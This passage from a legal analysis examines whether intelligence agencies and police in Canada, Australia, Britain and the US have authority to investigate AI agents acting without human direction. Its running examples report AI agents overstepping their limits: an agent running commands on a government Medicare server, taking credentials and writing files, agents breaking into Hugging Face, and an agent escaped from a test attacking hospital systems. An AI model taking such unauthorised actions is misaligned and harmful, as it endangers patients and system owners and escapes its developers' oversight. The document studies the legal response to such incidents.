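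The wider questioning power could help after an undirected attack, when the best witness may be an engineer in Sydney who did nothing wrong but knows what instruction an agent received and which safeguards were off. Before the change, ASIO could question the engineer only if the matter related to one of the three older heads. Now suspected sabotage is enough. But the new law doesn't change the definition of security, so it covers undirected harm only if one of the heads does. The meaning of "sabotage" also matters more to officials now, because a broad meaning would let ASIO compel answers after what might turn out to be an industrial accident. Critics such as Senator David Shoebridge already object that the regime lets ASIO interrogate people who aren't suspected of a crime.

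The minister introduced the bill in July 2025, almost a year before the Medicare intrusion, so it was not Parliament's response to AI agents.

### The United Kingdom: a general function with examples

Section 1 of the *Security Service Act 1989* gives MI5 a function, "the protection of national security and, in particular," protection against certain named threats. These are espionage, terrorism, sabotage, the activities of agents of foreign powers, and actions "intended to overthrow or undermine parliamentary democracy". The last two plainly involve people. ("Agents" here has its older meaning of people who work for a foreign power.)

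The words "in particular" normally introduce examples without limiting the general words before them, so a threat can come within MI5's function under the Act even if it resembles none of the examples. If Parliament had wanted a closed list, it could have left those two words out and written that MI5 protects national security against espionage, terrorism and so on. There is a respectable argument that the examples narrow the general phrase, so that "national security" should extend only to hostile human activity, but that reading gives "in particular" very little effect.

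The Act does not define national security either. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Rehman* (2001), a deportation case, Lord Hoffmann described it as the security of the United Kingdom and its people. The House of Lords left ministers wide discretion to judge what that security requires. A large enough failure of hospitals or power stations threatens the security of the people whether or not anyone intended it.

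MI5 has two other functions. It safeguards the country's economic well-being against threats from "the actions or intentions of persons outside the British Islands". The threat must come from a person, but the word "or" means that an action is enough, even without hostile intention. A company is legally a person, so a foreign company that releases a destructive agent has taken such an action. In 1996, Parliament added the other function, which is to support the police and other law enforcement agencies against serious crime. Like Australia's border head, this addition shows that a legislature can extend a mandate without redefining national security, though this function helps only if the incident involves a crime.

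MI5's Director General, Sir Ken McCallum, already talks as if undirected threats were part of the agency's work. In October 2025 he spoke of "potential future risks from non-human, autonomous AI systems" that may evade human control. The House of Lords Library quotes him as saying that AI "may never 'mean' us harm" but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm. His wording is close to the legal distinction between intention and effect. A year later he again described AI as a risk in itself as well as a tool for attackers, according to Al-Monitor's *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026).

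MI5 also opened an AI threat centre that month. *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) reports this alongside OpenAI's admission to British MPs that it could not give them assurances about rogue AI. The public accounts do not make clear how much of the centre's work concerns undirected harm. *Unpacking MI5's Warning on a 'New Era' of Security Threats* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) welcomes the centre mainly as a response to extremists who use AI, a threat clearly within MI5's function. The speech by MI5's head shows that the agency's leaders regard its function as wide enough to cover undirected harm, though a speech is not a legal ruling.

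#### What still limits MI5

Section 2 of the same Act makes the Director General responsible for ensuring that MI5 obtains only the information it needs for its functions, as the European Court of Human Rights noted in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*. MI5 therefore could not collect a company's entire store of user conversations merely because one of the company's AI agents had misbehaved. MI5 can read reports and talk to developers without special authority, but it needs a warrant to intercept communications or enter somebody's computer.

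Parliament can use vague words in a mandate because nobody is punished under it. The barrister Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's state threats legislation, points out that a criminal law built on a vague notion of national security would be too uncertain. His *Report of the Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation* (2025) also quotes MI5's definition of "state threats", which covers only actions by foreign governments. Under that definition, an undirected agent is not a state threat, even if it threatens national security. An event may therefore fall within MI5's function without being sabotage under the separate offence in the National Security Act 2023.

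### Two readings of "sabotage"

If investigators establish that the agent in the hospital network escaped from a test and that nobody wanted to harm the hospital, whether this is sabotage depends on what the word means in the agency's mandate. It could mean serious damage, whatever the cause, to systems that a country depends on, or only damage that somebody intended. No court in the three countries appears to have decided this question for an AI agent.

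Ordinary usage suggests that sabotage requires intention, and dictionary definitions usually include "deliberate" or an equivalent. Courts also interpret a word in light of the words around it (*noscitur a sociis*), and in these Acts sabotage appears beside espionage, terrorism and political violence, all of which people do on purpose. The sabotage offences in all three countries require a culpable state of mind, and a court would hesitate to give the word a very different meaning in a related security statute.

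Courts are also reluctant, as a matter of principle, to find that Parliament has authorised an intrusion on private rights unless it said so clearly. In *Coco v The Queen* (1994), the High Court of Australia held that general words in a law allowing police to use listening devices did not authorise them to break into premises to install one. An agency's mandate doesn't itself authorise a break-in, but warrants depend on it, so judges are likely to read the mandate with the same caution.

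The argument for interpreting "sabotage" by its effect starts from the statute's purpose. Australia's Acts Interpretation Act 1901 requires courts to prefer the interpretation that best achieves an Act's purpose, and Canada's Interpretation Act calls for a "fair, large and liberal" construction. A security service exists to protect people. Criminal law requires a guilty mind because punishing someone without one would be unfair, but that reason does not apply when CSIS opens a file, since doing so punishes no one.

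The wording of the ASIO Act provides another argument that sabotage need not be intentional. Parliament wrote "intended" into several of the defined heads but attached no such word to sabotage, so it evidently knew how to require intention when it wanted to. The counterargument is that "sabotage" already implies intention, so Parliament had no need to add the word.

Courts also treat a statute as "always speaking", which means that they apply it to developments its drafters could not have foreseen. A British statute of 1990, for example, defined an embryo by reference to completed fertilisation. Scientists later developed a cloning technique that could create an embryo without fertilisation, and opponents of cloning argued in *R (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2003) that the Act did not cover it. The House of Lords held that it did. Parliament had mentioned fertilisation because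 it knew of no other way to make an embryo, and had not meant to leave the new kind unregulated.

Someone who favours the effect reading can make the same argument about sabotage. In 1979, 1984 and 1989, only a human could find a weakness in a system, work round its defences and stop it running, so the word assumed a human without requiring one. The argument is attractive, but the comparison is imperfect. The drafters of 1990 had never seen an embryo created without fertilisation, whereas the drafters of the security statutes knew about serious accidents and left them to engineers, regulators and emergency services.

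The intention reading seems stronger in Canada and Australia. The effect reading would cover every large software failure, and a court would be reluctant to give a secret agency authority over those. A judge might adopt a middle reading, in which sabotage means purposeful interference with a vital system and the purpose may be the machine's. An agent that gets past a hospital's access controls to reach its objective behaves more like a saboteur than a natural hazard. This reading would avoid the overbreadth, but it would require a court to attribute purpose to something the law otherwise treats as an object. The court would also have to decide whether intending to get past the controls is enough if the harm to patients was a side effect.

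In Britain less depends on the answer, because sabotage is only an example there.

### From suspicion to investigation to warrant

An agency can investigate suspected sabotage before proving it. In Canada, CSIS may collect information, so far as strictly necessary, about activities it suspects on reasonable grounds of being threats. An unexplained attack on a hospital would often meet that standard, because skilled attackers do sabotage hospitals and an agent of unknown origin could well be theirs. In the first days, not knowing who operates the agent therefore helps establish that CSIS has a mandate to investigate.

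CSIS normally needs a warrant from a Federal Court judge to intercept communications or search a computer. It must believe on reasonable grounds that the warrant is required to investigate a threat to the security of Canada, so the application depends on the same four limbs. Xu and colleagues worried that an applicant must also specify classes of person, which is awkward when software seems to be doing everything. But the Act requires a target's identity only if CSIS knows it, so a missing operator does not by itself defeat an application. They also complained that CSIS had only one type of warrant and recommended additional judicial orders. In 2024 Parliament added orders to preserve and produce information, which are well suited to obtaining an agent's logs from a company within a Canadian court's jurisdiction.

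The early stage is easier in Australia. Section 17 of the ASIO Act lets ASIO obtain and evaluate intelligence "relevant to security", subject to ministerial guidelines, and doesn't require reasonable suspicion. For a warrant to access a computer, the Attorney-General must be satisfied, on reasonable grounds, that the access will substantially assist the collection of intelligence on a matter important to security. The target can be a particular computer, regardless of who uses it. Intercepting telephone and internet traffic is harder because the main type of warrant for it refers to a person who is, or may be, engaged in activities prejudicial to security. ASIO could therefore be able to get a warrant to access a rented server but struggle to get one to intercept its traffic.

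If investigators learn that nobody directed the agent, and sabotage requires intention, the incident falls outside the definition in both countries. CSIS no longer has a suspected threat to investigate, and ASIO no longer has a matter of security. Neither agency then has a basis for a warrant or for further collection under its ordinary mandate. Either can pass what it knows to another body that has authority, such as the police if a crime may have been committed. ASIO can also assist certain other agencies, and it advises government bodies on protective security, which could include how to defend a server against AI agents. But its functions don't include carrying out security measures inside another government authority, so it could not have taken over the repair of the Medicare portal.

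Both agencies can also collect foreign intelligence inside their own countries, a power that does not depend on any of these definitions. In Australia this means intelligence about the "capabilities, intentions or activities of people or organisations outside Australia". A foreign developer is an organisation, and an agent it runs is surely part of its capabilities and activities, with no hostile purpose required. For intrusive collection, ASIO would need a warrant based on advice from the defence or foreign minister that the collection serves national security, foreign relations or national economic well-being. CSIS can similarly gather information within Canada about foreign states, people and companies at a minister's request, if it relates to defence or international affairs. These powers might help a government learn what a developer's systems can do, but they are a poor way to respond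 to an emergency. Ministers might also reasonably hesitate to use them against an American company that is already answering questions.

The British process differs because the broad concept of national security also applies at the warrant stage. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can issue an interception warrant if it is necessary in the interests of national security and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner must normally approve it. In the earlier investigation, a foreign company telephones on the fourth day to admit that its own escaped agent is attacking the hospital. That admission would undermine a Canadian warrant based on suspected sabotage. A British minister could still conclude that the agent endangers national security while it is running, but would have to show why MI5 needs to intercept its traffic when the company has offered its logs.

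### The three cases under the three Acts

To compare the mandates, we assume that each incident happened in the country whose law applies, with a Canadian or British server in place of the Australian one.

| Case | CSIS Act | ASIO Act | Security Service Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare case | Within the mandate at first; probably outside once the developer explains | The same, with foreign intelligence as a possible alternative | Arguably within the function, but little need for intrusive powers |
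| Gym case | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Untraced-operator case | Within while CSIS reasonably suspects sabotage; doubtful if nobody intended the harm | The same | Within if the disruption is serious, probably even if nobody intended it |

If Services Australia had found the Medicare intrusion itself in June, ASIO could properly have investigated it as possible espionage, because someone had run commands on a government server, taken credentials and tried to reach non-public data. OpenAI removed most of that suspicion by naming its own model in its email. The agent took files because its research task required a number, which is probably not espionage in the ordinary sense. Sabotage is an even weaker fit, because the published accounts describe no serious disruption. Canada's limb (a) leads to the same result for the same reasons, and limb (b) does not apply unless "foreign influenced"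 covers a company that did not know what its agent was doing.

MI5 could argue that an AI agent with stolen credentials inside a government health system concerns national security even if the data were not sensitive. It would have good reason to learn how the intrusion worked, because the next agent might reach more sensitive data. To do so, it could read the developer's report and examine the server with the owner's permission. MI5's economic function does not strengthen the argument, because an intrusion into one statistics portal does not threaten the economy.

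The gym case falls outside the security agencies' mandates in all three countries because the harm is too small, so the question of intention doesn't arise. A booking system is not a vital service, and even the broadest reading of sabotage or national security doesn't, and shouldn't, cover a place on a waiting list.

In the untraced-operator case, CSIS and ASIO can start work at once, because a hostile operator remains a realistic explanation and neither agency needs a name. If they find nothing, the suspicion may remain reasonable for months. But if they find an abandoned agent that nobody aimed at the hospital, the mandate no longer covers the case if it is read as requiring intention, even though patients are still at risk. Canada's limb (b) might then help a little, because the servers are abroad and the attack threatens people, but CSIS would still have to identify some foreign influence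 beyond the servers' location.

MI5's mandate covers such harms more clearly, provided that the disruption is large enough. A single hospital losing its appointment system for an afternoon would be only a local emergency. In 2017 the WannaCry worm, which the British government attributed to North Korean hackers, disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England, although investigators did not think its makers had targeted the health service. Harm on that scale would threaten the security of the country's people whether a state released the program or an operator lost track of it.

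## Check United States intelligence and surveillance law

The United States has no security service whose founding Act lists threats, as the Acts for CSIS, ASIO and MI5 do. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) does the equivalent domestic work, but it is also a police force. American law divides its surveillance into two categories, crime and foreign intelligence, and an official who wants to monitor an AI agent's traffic usually has to show that the facts fit one of them.

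### How the law came to have two headings

The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution protects "the people" against unreasonable searches. In 1967 the Supreme Court applied the amendment's warrant requirement to eavesdropping in criminal investigations, and Congress passed a criminal wiretap statute in 1968. Liu (2021) explains in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* that in 1972 the Court rejected warrantless electronic surveillance of domestic organisations for national security purposes, but indicated that it might decide differently about foreign powers and their agents. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) created a separate procedure for foreign cases, with a specialised court that sits in secret.

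To approve a criminal wiretap, a judge must find probable cause that "an individual" has committed, is committing or is about to commit one of a list of crimes, which includes computer hacking. Under FISA's main procedure, the judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. Suppose an AI agent gets out of a company's test and breaks into a government server, and nobody intended the break-in. A judge might be unable to approve a wiretap under either procedure, because there may be no individual who committed a crime and there is no foreign power involved.

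However, the legal gap arises only when investigators learn that nobody committed a crime, which takes a while. Until they know who ran the agent, they can treat the break-in as a possible crime. They can also get an ordinary search warrant for a company's stored logs without naming a suspect, provided they have probable cause to expect evidence of a crime.

### Where a FISA application would fail

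FISA's key terms are in 50 U.S.C. 1801, the U.S. Code's *Definitions* section for foreign intelligence surveillance.

| Term | What it covers | Where an undirected agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign power | Foreign governments, factions and political organisations; entities that a foreign government directs and controls; terrorist groups; entities that spread weapons of mass destruction | No government directs or controls it |
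| Agent of a foreign power | A "person" who, under most limbs, acts "for or on behalf of a foreign power", often "knowingly" | Possibly "person" and "knowingly"; certainly "for or on behalf of" |
| Person | An individual, group, entity, association, corporation or foreign power | Probably fails, though "entity" leaves room for argument |
| Sabotage | Activities that violate the federal sabotage statutes | The state of mind those crimes require |
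| Foreign intelligence information | Information about hostile foreign acts, or about a foreign power or "foreign territory" and relating to national security | It may not fail |

FISA's definition of "person" is a complete list, but one term on it, "entity", is vague enough that a lawyer could argue that it covers a running program. The surrounding words describe humans and bodies that humans form, so a court would probably reject the argument. Even if the argument succeeded, it would achieve little, because the program would still have to be working for a foreign power.

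The government could avoid the question of whether the agent is a person by naming the company behind it as the target, since a company is plainly a person. But OpenAI is incorporated in the United States, so it is also a "United States person", which FISA protects more strongly. Such a company is an agent of a foreign power only if it knowingly engages in one of a few listed activities, such as spying or sabotage for a foreign power, or knowingly helps someone else to do so. The application therefore fails the "for or on behalf of a foreign power" requirement, whichever target the government names.

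The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) notes that an application for a surveillance order must give the target's identity only "if known", and otherwise a description. The application must also contain a sworn statement of the facts that make the applicant believe the target is a foreign power or its agent. In the untraced-operator case, an FBI officer could describe the rented server in detail but could not honestly swear to anything about whom it served. In an emergency, the Attorney General can start surveillance before the court rules, but only if the facts needed for an order already exist.

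FISA defines sabotage by reference to chapter 105 of the federal criminal code, whose main peacetime offence requires an intent to harm the national defence. The term therefore cannot be read to cover all serious damage regardless of cause. That reading remains arguable in Canada and Australia, where the security statutes do not define sabotage.

The definition of "foreign intelligence information" is broader, because it describes what the government may look for instead of whom it may watch. Information about a server abroad that is shutting down American hospitals concerns "foreign territory" and relates to the security of the United States, so it might qualify even if no foreign government is involved. In 2024, Congress widened the definition to include the international production, distribution and financing of illicit synthetic drugs "driving overdose deaths". That addition doesn't mention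 a foreign power, so it covers traffickers who work only for themselves. Congress could add AI agents in the same way, but under FISA's main procedure the government would still need a target who meets the foreign power test.

### Section 702 at the end of 2026

Section 702 of FISA, which Congress enacted in 2008, set looser requirements for targets. It let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American communications providers without a court order for each target. The target did not have to be a foreign power's agent, as long as the purpose of the collection was to acquire foreign intelligence information.

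The authority expired on 12 June 2026, but collection continues because orders already in force run until their own expiry dates. The secret court reportedly approved a year's collection in March. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites the Brennan Center's calculation that collection can go on until 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need an individual order for each target under the foreign power test, according to the Congressional Research Service.

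Supporters want to attach a renewal of Section 702 to the annual defence bill before the new Congress takes office. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a supporter of renewal, expects "a very different 702" if it slips into next year (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Congress had not decided by mid-November. The main dispute, over whether officials should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications, has no bearing on AI agents.

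Section 702 also requires the target to be a person. Targets must be "non-U.S. persons" whom the agencies reasonably believe to be outside the United States, and FISA's definition of "person" applies. In practice, agencies designate a target by a phone number or email address that the target uses, and they had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. For the hospital attack, they might target whoever rented the server, through the email account used to rent it. They would need some reason to think that the renter was a foreigner abroad. The server's location is poor evidence of that, since someone in the United States can rent a server in another country. The attack would also have to fall within the subjects that the court approved in March.

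If the renter abandoned the agent months ago, the email account may be inactive while the agent keeps running. The government would then have a lawful target but nothing useful to collect.

### The lone wolf amendment

Congress has once before dropped the requirement of a link to a foreign power because it hindered an urgent investigation. In August 2001 the FBI detained Zacarias Moussaoui, a French national whose visa had expired. Agents suspected him of planning an attack with airliners and wanted to search his laptop under FISA. According to Liu, citing the 9/11 Commission's report, the FBI concluded that it could not show he was working for a foreign power, which under FISA can include a terrorist group, and it never submitted an application. The attacks of 11 September followed within weeks, and it is unclear whether a search would have prevented them.

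Members of Congress proposed amendments in 2002 and 2003, and one became law as section 6001 of the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. It widened the definition of a foreign power's agent to cover anyone who took part in international terrorism or prepared for it, unless he or she was a United States person. The government no longer had to connect such a person with any government or group. The label was a legal fiction because the "agent" might have no principal.

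The amendment excluded American citizens and permanent residents. Its supporters argued that terrorists were increasingly organising or radicalising themselves, so investigators might find no group to link them to. Senators Leahy and Feingold replied that the FBI could lawfully have searched the laptop under FISA as it stood or with an ordinary criminal warrant. Feingold also feared that FISA would be used in place of criminal law, which gives suspects stronger protections.

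As far as anyone has disclosed, the government never used the lone wolf power. The Justice Department acknowledged in 2009 that no investigation had relied on it, and in 2015 an FBI spokesman said the same while calling it "a very important tool to have in our toolbox". Chesney (2015), in *Why Is the Lone Wolf FISA Provision Never Used?*, offers two explanations. The exclusion of Americans removed many possible cases, and the FISA court may have accepted such a broad idea of acting for a terrorist group that investigators could meet the ordinary test without the provision. If the second explanation is right, the existing definition was already being read broadly enough to make the amendment unnecessary. Such a reading would be harder to apply to an AI agent. Under a loose reading of "on behalf of", a court could treat a sympathiser as a member of a group, but it couldn't treat a lost research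 agent as acting for anyone.

Congress gave the amendment an expiry date and repeatedly extended it, with a one-day lapse in June 2015. The amendment expired on 15 March 2020. The House and Senate passed different versions of a renewal bill that spring but never reconciled them. An exception preserves the power for investigations that began, or offences that took place, before the amendment expired. The U.S. Code of January 2026 has the word "Omitted" where the amendment's text used to be.

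Even at its broadest, the amendment applied only to a person. It also required "international terrorism", which FISA defines as violent or dangerous acts that would be crimes, that cross borders, and that "appear to be intended" to coerce a population or influence a government. The test for intention is fairly loose because it depends on how the acts look, not on what anyone was thinking. An agent that shut down hospitals and published political demands might appear to have such an intention, but one that shut down a hospital while looking for computing power would not.

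A similar provision is still in force. It covers any non-American who "engages in the international proliferation of weapons of mass destruction", also without requiring a link to a foreign power, and unlike the lone wolf amendment it has no expiry date. Congress was evidently willing to drop the foreign power requirement when the danger was grave enough. Both provisions still require a person, presumably because no one considered that the danger might come from something else.

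### Executive Order 12333 and the FBI's guidelines

FISA regulates certain investigative methods. An official who wants to know what the agencies may investigate in general has to look at rules the executive branch wrote for itself.

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981 and later presidents amended, governs American intelligence work, including much of the collection abroad that FISA does not reach. It defines counterintelligence as gathering information about and acting against international terrorism, as well as espionage, other intelligence activities, sabotage or assassinations "for or on behalf of foreign powers, organizations, or persons, or their agents". This is wider than FISA because it includes foreign organisations and persons. It covers foreign hobbyists and foreign AI companies but not American companies, so an agent that escaped from a laboratory in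 Paris would fit the order better than one that escaped from a laboratory in San Francisco.

The Attorney General's Guidelines for Domestic FBI Operations (2008) apply the order inside the United States. They define a "threat to the national security" as any of the following:

- international terrorism
- espionage and other intelligence activities, sabotage and assassination "by, for, or on behalf of foreign powers, organizations, or persons"
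- foreign computer intrusion
- "other matters determined by the Attorney General, consistent with Executive Order 12333" or its successor

"Foreign computer intrusion" includes any attempt to "scan, probe, or gain unauthorized access" to a computer in the United States. That describes what OpenAI's agent did in Australia well, but the definition applies only if the intrusion is by, for or on behalf of a foreign power. Under the guidelines, investigators judge this by considering how far the foreign power provides control or direction, money or materials, or leadership and assignments.

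#### Could the Attorney General simply add AI agents?

The last item on the list does not mention an actor. An Attorney General could determine that serious harm from AI systems outside human control is a threat to the national security, and the FBI could then investigate such harm on that basis. No such determination appears to be public.

The determination's validity depends on the meaning of "consistent with". If the phrase means that the matter must fall within the order's own categories, the determination fails, because the order's definition of counterintelligence requires a foreign party or a terrorist. A court might also read the general words narrowly in light of the items listed before them, all of which involve hostile people. But "consistent with" more naturally means "not contrary to", and a catch-all that covered only what the order already covered would be nearly useless. The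 order also tells agencies to give special emphasis to threats from weapons of mass destruction, without specifying who holds them. The wider reading seems to me to fit the language better, though it leaves a great deal to one official's discretion.

The point would be hard to test in court, because the guidelines are internal guidance and create no rights that a person can enforce. That should worry anyone who likes the idea. Brzozowski (2025), a former Justice Department lawyer, describes in *The Bondi Memo's Quiet Rewriting of Domestic Terrorism Rules* how an Attorney General's memo redirected domestic terrorism work towards "Antifa aligned extremists" without changing the guidelines. Brzozowski does not discuss the catch-all, but the same risk applies to it. A phrase such as "AI systems outside human control" could be stretched to include the researchers who study those systems or the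 hobbyists who run them.

The determination would also achieve less than it seems to, because the guidelines require the FBI to obey the Constitution and every statute. A new heading could give the FBI a reason to investigate, but a FISA order would still require a foreign power.

#### What the FBI can do without it

The FBI can usually investigate under the other heading, crime. The guidelines let it open a preliminary investigation based on any information that indicates a possible federal crime, and they don't require it to label a case as criminal or national security. The investigation can be based on an "activity" that may be a crime, so agents don't need a suspect.

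Before that stage, the FBI can open an assessment, which requires an authorised purpose but no particular factual basis, according to a summary of the rules by Congress's audit office (GAO, 2026). In an assessment, FBI agents can interview people, consult public sources and government records, and accept whatever a company volunteers. They can also look for weaknesses that criminals or spies might exploit. These modest methods might be enough for an incident like the Medicare one, where the developer volunteered information. The FBI is better placed here than CSIS or ASIO because it doesn't have to pass the case to another agency when a suspected foreign threat is ruled out.

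### If nobody is there, does anybody have privacy?

The absence of a directing human has so far been an obstacle for the government, but its lawyers could also use it to their advantage. The Fourth Amendment protects people. FISA governs several methods, including physical searches, but its wiretapping rules apply only to "electronic surveillance", and three of the four parts of that definition apply only where "a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy". The lawyers could argue that a program has no privacy, so officials need no warrant to watch an abandoned agent send commands from one server to another.

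The premise seems right, since it is hard to imagine a court giving a runaway program Fourth Amendment rights of its own. But an agent's traffic usually also contains information about people. An agent that has broken into a hospital may be carrying patients' records and doctors' emails. A personal assistant carries its user's instructions, calendar and perhaps passwords. Under FISA, these people can be "aggrieved persons", a term that covers anyone whose communications were subject to the surveillance, as well as the target.

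The extent of those people's constitutional protection is less certain. In the cases Liu reviews, the Supreme Court allowed the government to obtain bank records without a warrant in 1976, reasoning that people expect less privacy in information a third party holds. In 2018 it held that obtaining seven days of a phone's location history was a search, but it declined to consider national security collection. Lower courts protect the contents of emails. The reasoning of the older cases fits badly when an intruder has stolen a patient's records, because the patient never chose to share them with the intruder.

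The argument also conflicts with two statutory rules that don't depend on anyone's expectation of privacy. FISA's remaining limb applies when the government, working inside the country and without either side's consent, obtains the contents of a message sent by wire or cable, as long as a person at one end is in the United States. A hospital corporation is a person, so messages to it are covered even if a machine sent every word. The criminal wiretap statute is broader. It has a general ban on intercepting electronic communications, which it defines as transfers of signs, signals or data, without mentioning who sends them. The same statute protects spoken conversation only when the speaker is a person who expects not to be overheard. Congress evidently knew how to make protection depend on a speaker's expectations and did not do so for data.

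#### The computer trespasser exception

Congress made an exception for hackers in 2001. Investigators do not need a court order to intercept a "computer trespasser's" communications on the computer the trespasser broke into if the owner agrees, the investigation is lawful and the contents are likely to be relevant. They must not pick up anyone else's communications. FISA refers to the same exception.

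A computer trespasser, however, is "a person who accesses a protected computer without authorization". The wiretap statute's list of persons includes individuals, companies, partnerships and trusts, but not the vague term "entity" that FISA uses. If the government insists that nobody is behind the agent, the trespasser exception doesn't apply and the general ban on interception does. To use the exception, the government has to treat the agent's access as the access of whoever runs it, and that person may have rights.

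That second approach makes sense when the agent has an operator. If OpenAI's agent breaks into a server, it is fair to say that OpenAI accessed it. But the definition excludes anyone the owner knows has a contract for access to any part of the computer. OpenAI has published models on Hugging Face, which its agents broke into in July. For the first five days, Hugging Face did not know who the intruder was, so the exception could have applied. Once OpenAI identified itself, Hugging Face arguably knew that the trespasser was an account holder, and the exception would no longer have applied.

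Relying on consent is safer. Both FISA and the wiretap statute allow monitoring when a party to the communication consents, and a hospital is normally a party to commands that an intruder sends to the hospital's machines. It is harder to treat the hospital as a party when the agent only passes through its network to reach another system, which is the sort of case the trespasser exception was meant to solve.

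### The three cases on American soil

If the agent in the Medicare case had entered a US government health portal instead, and the agency had noticed it in June, the FBI could have opened an investigation that day, because running commands on a government server without permission looks like a crime and might have been a foreign intrusion. The agency could have consented to monitoring of its own server. The government could not have obtained a FISA order without evidence that a foreign state was involved. Once OpenAI explained what had happened, the FBI could no longer have investigated on foreign intelligence grounds, because section 702 does not allow the targeting of an American company and nothing suggests that OpenAI was acting for a foreign power. The FBI could have continued only while a federal crime remained possible, and could have asked OpenAI for its logs in the meantime.

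The gym case belongs under neither heading. A foreign power would have no interest in a gym's waiting list, and a national security investigation of the customer would be clearly unjustified. The computer trespasser exception probably would not apply either, because a gym member normally has a contract to use the booking system.

In the untraced-operator case, the FBI has enough grounds to begin investigating at once, and the hospital's consent covers monitoring on its own network. If evidence of a hostile state turns up, FISA becomes available. If the evidence points to an unidentified foreigner abroad, section 702 might help until March 2027, provided that the attack falls within the approved subjects and the renter uses an American provider. The worst result for investigators would be if somebody had rented the server for a harmless purpose and forgotten about it. They could not then get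 a criminal wiretap order, because no individual would be committing a crime, or a FISA order, because no foreign power would be involved. Intelligence agencies might still collect information abroad under Executive Order 12333 if they could connect the agent with a foreign person or organisation. Otherwise they would have only what the hospital, the hosting company and other governments were willing to share.

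## Look for a criminal offence and someone who committed it

Police need a suspected crime before they can use most of their powers, so an official should look for an offence even when nobody expects a trial. Under Britain's Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a magistrate can issue an ordinary search warrant only if there are reasonable grounds for believing that somebody has committed an indictable offence, roughly one that a jury can try. The other three countries have similar rules. Officers who want a hosting company's logs need an offence that fits the facts they have, but they need not name a suspect or prove what anyone intended.

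Most serious crimes require both a harmful act and a guilty state of mind, normally in the same defendant. When an AI agent breaks into a system without human direction, there may be nobody with a guilty mind, but investigators who don't yet know who ran the agent can still reasonably suspect that someone had one. If a developer later explains that its test went wrong, the suspicion weakens, but by then the police may already have the logs. Suspicion is less likely to weaken during a search, which is usually over in a day, than during an interception that has to run for months.

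### The stronger powers in the National Security Act 2023

The United Kingdom's *National Security Act 2023* is a good statute to examine because it is recent and Parliament tried hard to leave no gaps. *State Threats Legislation in 2024*, by the Act's independent reviewer (Hall, 2025), describes a clear policy of excluding loopholes, particularly those that technology might open.

The Act gives police stronger powers than they have in ordinary cases. They can arrest someone they reasonably suspect of involvement in "foreign power threat activity" and, with a judge's approval, hold that person for up to 14 days before charge. The term covers the Act's main offences. It also covers acts that endanger life or create a serious risk to public health or safety, as an attack on a hospital would, but only if the Act's foreign power condition is met. In such a case, the Act's search warrants depend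 on the same condition.

The Act's disclosure order would also be useful against a company that rents out servers. In the government's own example, which Hall relays, police suspect that a foreign saboteur is trying to buy specialist computer equipment and require the suppliers to hand over information. Here too the investigation must concern foreign power threat activity, so police who have no evidence of a foreign link should use their ordinary powers. They will be tempted to assume a link in order to use the Act's better powers. Hall expects overreach under the Act more in investigations than in court, because few officials check a decision to arrest or search, whereas the Attorney General must consent to nearly every prosecution.

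### Section 12, element by element

Section 12 of the *National Security Act 2023* creates an offence of sabotage with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Suppose the agent in the Medicare case had entered a British government health server instead of an Australian one.

The offence applies to "a person", which includes OpenAI and its engineers but not the agent. Every other element of the offence must therefore be true of the company or of somebody who worked there.

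That person must have engaged in conduct that "results in damage to any asset". This element is very wide and is probably met. Assets include electronic systems and information, and damage includes alteration or interference, even if temporary. Copying statistics would probably not be enough, but the agent also wrote files to the server, which a prosecutor could call an alteration. OpenAI's conduct was to run the model with access to the internet. Its lawyers might argue that the agent's own choices caused the damage, relying on *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), in which the House of Lords held that a drug dealer had not caused the death of a customer who freely injected himself. But that principle is based on respect for the free choices of informed adults, and a court would probably not extend it to software.

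The person must also have intended damage to an asset or been reckless about it. In English criminal law, people are reckless if they unreasonably take a risk they know about. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop, and the fire spread much further than they expected. The House of Lords quashed their convictions because a defendant has to be aware of the risk, however obvious it would be to somebody else. The published evidence doesn't establish whether OpenAI was reckless, which depends on what its staff knew in June 2026. If they had already seen models force their way into systems during tests, and then ran this one with weaker safeguards, a prosecutor would have a serious argument that it was.

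The case fails on the purpose requirement. The person must act for a purpose that is "prejudicial to the safety or interests of the United Kingdom", and must know, or "ought reasonably to know", that it is. OpenAI's purpose was to train and evaluate a model. A prosecutor could try to get round this with *Chandler v Director of Public Prosecutions*, in which protesters against nuclear weapons had planned to immobilise an airfield. The House of Lords treated stopping the aircraft as their purpose, whatever their ultimate aim. By analogy, the immediate purpose in the Medicare case was to get into the server. But that aim emerged during the agent's work, and no human is known to have shared it. The words "ought reasonably to know" relax the knowledge requirement, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that a person had the purpose.

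#### The foreign power condition

The final element of section 12 is the condition in section 31. A prosecutor can satisfy it in two ways, which Hall calls tasked and untasked.

Conduct is tasked if the person carries it out "for or on behalf of a foreign power" and knows, or ought reasonably to know, that they are doing so. Conduct is for or on behalf of a foreign power if that power instigated, directed or controlled it, paid for it, collaborated in it or agreed to it. Hall thinks that tolerating conduct is not the same as agreeing to it, so a state does not task a hacking group on its territory merely by ignoring it.

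Conduct is untasked if the person intends it to benefit a foreign power. The person needs no contact with the foreign power, and the foreign power need not know about the conduct. The prosecution doesn't have to identify which country the defendant meant to help. Parliament had in mind officials who plan to sell secrets to the highest bidder, but this version also covers people who hack out of patriotism for a government that never asked them to. Hall points out that it also makes proof easier, because it is very difficult to show that a particular state secretly gave an order.

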